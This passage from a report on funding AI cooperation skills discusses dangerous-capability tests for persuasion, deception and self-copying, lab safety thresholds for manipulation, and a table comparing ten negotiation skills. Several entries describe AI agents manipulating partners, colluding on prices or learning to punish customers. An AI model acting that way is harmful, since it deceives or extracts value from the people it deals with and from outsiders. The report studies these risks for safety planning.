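Of the cooperative skills, persuasion has received the most attention from the laboratories. Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind tests new models for dangerous capabilities. In the interview, he reported that the first version of Gemini, the company's language model, scored 3 out of 5 for persuasion and deception, and 2 or less for hacking, spreading copies of itself and reasoning about its own situation. He called the scale very subjective, and the model is now several generations old. Such tests are meant to support commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard".

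The laboratories have not agreed on whether manipulation deserves such a commitment. OpenAI included persuasion among the risks it tracked in its 2023 Preparedness Framework. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would deal with the problem through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, on a scale likely to cause severe harm. Laboratories revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

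OpenAI's choice has some merit. The training that makes a model persuasive also makes it informative, and even a strict rule about capability would not help a company identify which conversations are manipulative. Rules about use can forbid a political campaign from using a model to pose as a thousand voters. But a company can enforce such rules only on its own service, and they do nothing once anyone can download a similarly persuasive model.

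Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation covers the worst cases but leaves out most of what this report has described. Suppose one company's shopping agent consistently bargains slightly better than its customers' agents, and a million households each lose 800 dollars a year. The total loss is 800 million dollars, but no household is severely harmed and nobody's beliefs have changed. A manipulation threshold would not detect bargaining skill, one-sided commitment or collusion, because they are not persuasion.

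### Ten skills and four tests

A funder can compare skills by asking whether each one works only if the other side consents to its use, what happens when only one side has it, who outside the deal it might harm, and whether it would be developed without special effort. The table answers these questions for ten skills and gives the main kind of support for the answers.

| Skill | Needs the other side's consent? | When only one side has it | Who may pay outside the deal | Would it arrive anyway? | Main support |
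|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Partly: the listener can ignore it | Harmless to a careful listener, costly to a trusting one | Sellers in a rigged auction | Yes | Theory |
| Trusted mediators | Yes | The side that controls the mediator can slant it | People absent from the talks | Partly | Experiments with people |
| Reputation | Partly: partners choose whether to rely on it | Helps the side that can see the records | Newcomers with no record | Yes, on large platforms | Experiments with AI agents, and online markets |
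| Verification | Yes, but silence may look like an admission | Prevents some fights, and exposes weak parties in others | Customers, if cartel members verify prices | Partly | Theory |
| Multilateral commitment | Yes, from everyone who signs | Useless alone | Customers and suppliers | Partly | Theory |
| One-sided commitment | No | Helps its owner, often at the other side's expense | Anyone near the crash if two commitments clash | Probably | Theory |
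| Theory of mind | No | Mixed: the partner sometimes gains and sometimes loses | Targets of a group that cooperates well | Yes | Experiments with AI agents |
| Persuasion | Only to start the conversation | Helps the persuader | Everyone affected by what people come to believe | Yes | Large experiments with people |
| Shaping how others learn | No | Raises the total, and the shaper keeps most of it | Unknown | Unclear | Simulations of simple agents |
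| Punishment | No, unless the parties agreed on rules first | Sustains cooperation or extortion | Customers of a cartel | Yes | Simulated markets, and less directly petrol prices |

No skill does well on every test. For every skill except shaping, the table lists someone outside the deal who may be harmed, and researchers have studied shaping almost entirely in games without outsiders. Asking which outsiders might be harmed is therefore less useful for choosing a skill than for deciding which safeguards to build with it. For instance, a tool for multilateral commitments could refuse to enforce agreements that set prices.

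Asking whether a skill requires the other party's consent and whether it would be developed anyway separates the skills better, and the answers seem connected. A company can sell a persuasive agent to a single customer, who benefits even if nobody else buys one. A mediator is useful only if both sides accept it. Skills that need both sides to take part are harder to sell, so companies probably supply too few of them. If so, funding makes the most difference for the same skills that protect the other party by requiring consent. Reputation is an exception, because a platform such as eBay deals with both sides and profits when they trust each other.

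This makes trusted mediators, verification and multilateral commitment the best candidates for special effort, but the support for them is thin. The evidence for mediators comes from short discussions among strangers, and the experiment in which facilitators shifted real money between charities shows that a mediator can change a result without anybody intending it. The case for verification and multilateral commitment rests mostly on arguments from small games. Verification would also help disloyal overseers trust one another, so the versions worth funding are those people can inspect, such as a neutral service that keeps a record of what it has confirmed.

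The evidence is stronger for the skills that look more harmful. Large experiments show how persuasive AI can be when only one side has it. Simulated markets show that programs can learn punishment on their own and use it against customers. For theory of mind, direct evidence from small models shows that training one side can benefit the pair while most of the gains go to one partner. Judging by experiments alone, we know more about which skills to avoid than about which to advance. This imbalance may partly reflect what researchers chose to test, since persuasion is easier to study than a treaty.

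The answers about which skills would be developed anyway are the least certain. They rest mostly on reasoning about what companies want, so a change in the market could overturn them. For example, if fraud by AI agents became common enough, firms might start to pay for verification, and a charity that had spent years on it would have sped up its development by only a few months.

Mediation usually needs the consent of the people involved, but that consent gives staff little protection if their employer chooses the mediator. The track record that Rob Wiblin suggested in the interview might help, because everyone can test a model on old disputes and then use exactly the same model for the new one, which isn't possible with a human judge. This works only if the staff can check that the employer hasn't replaced the model or altered its instructions, which is itself a verification problem.

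For persuasion, shaping and one-sided commitment, the sensible work is mostly defensive, such as training agents to notice when a partner is teaching them to accept bad terms. Defensive work is also dual-use, because agents need skilled opponents to practise against. Training an agent to resist extortion, for example, requires building an extorter. Researchers can publish the resistant agent and the test results but withhold the opponent.
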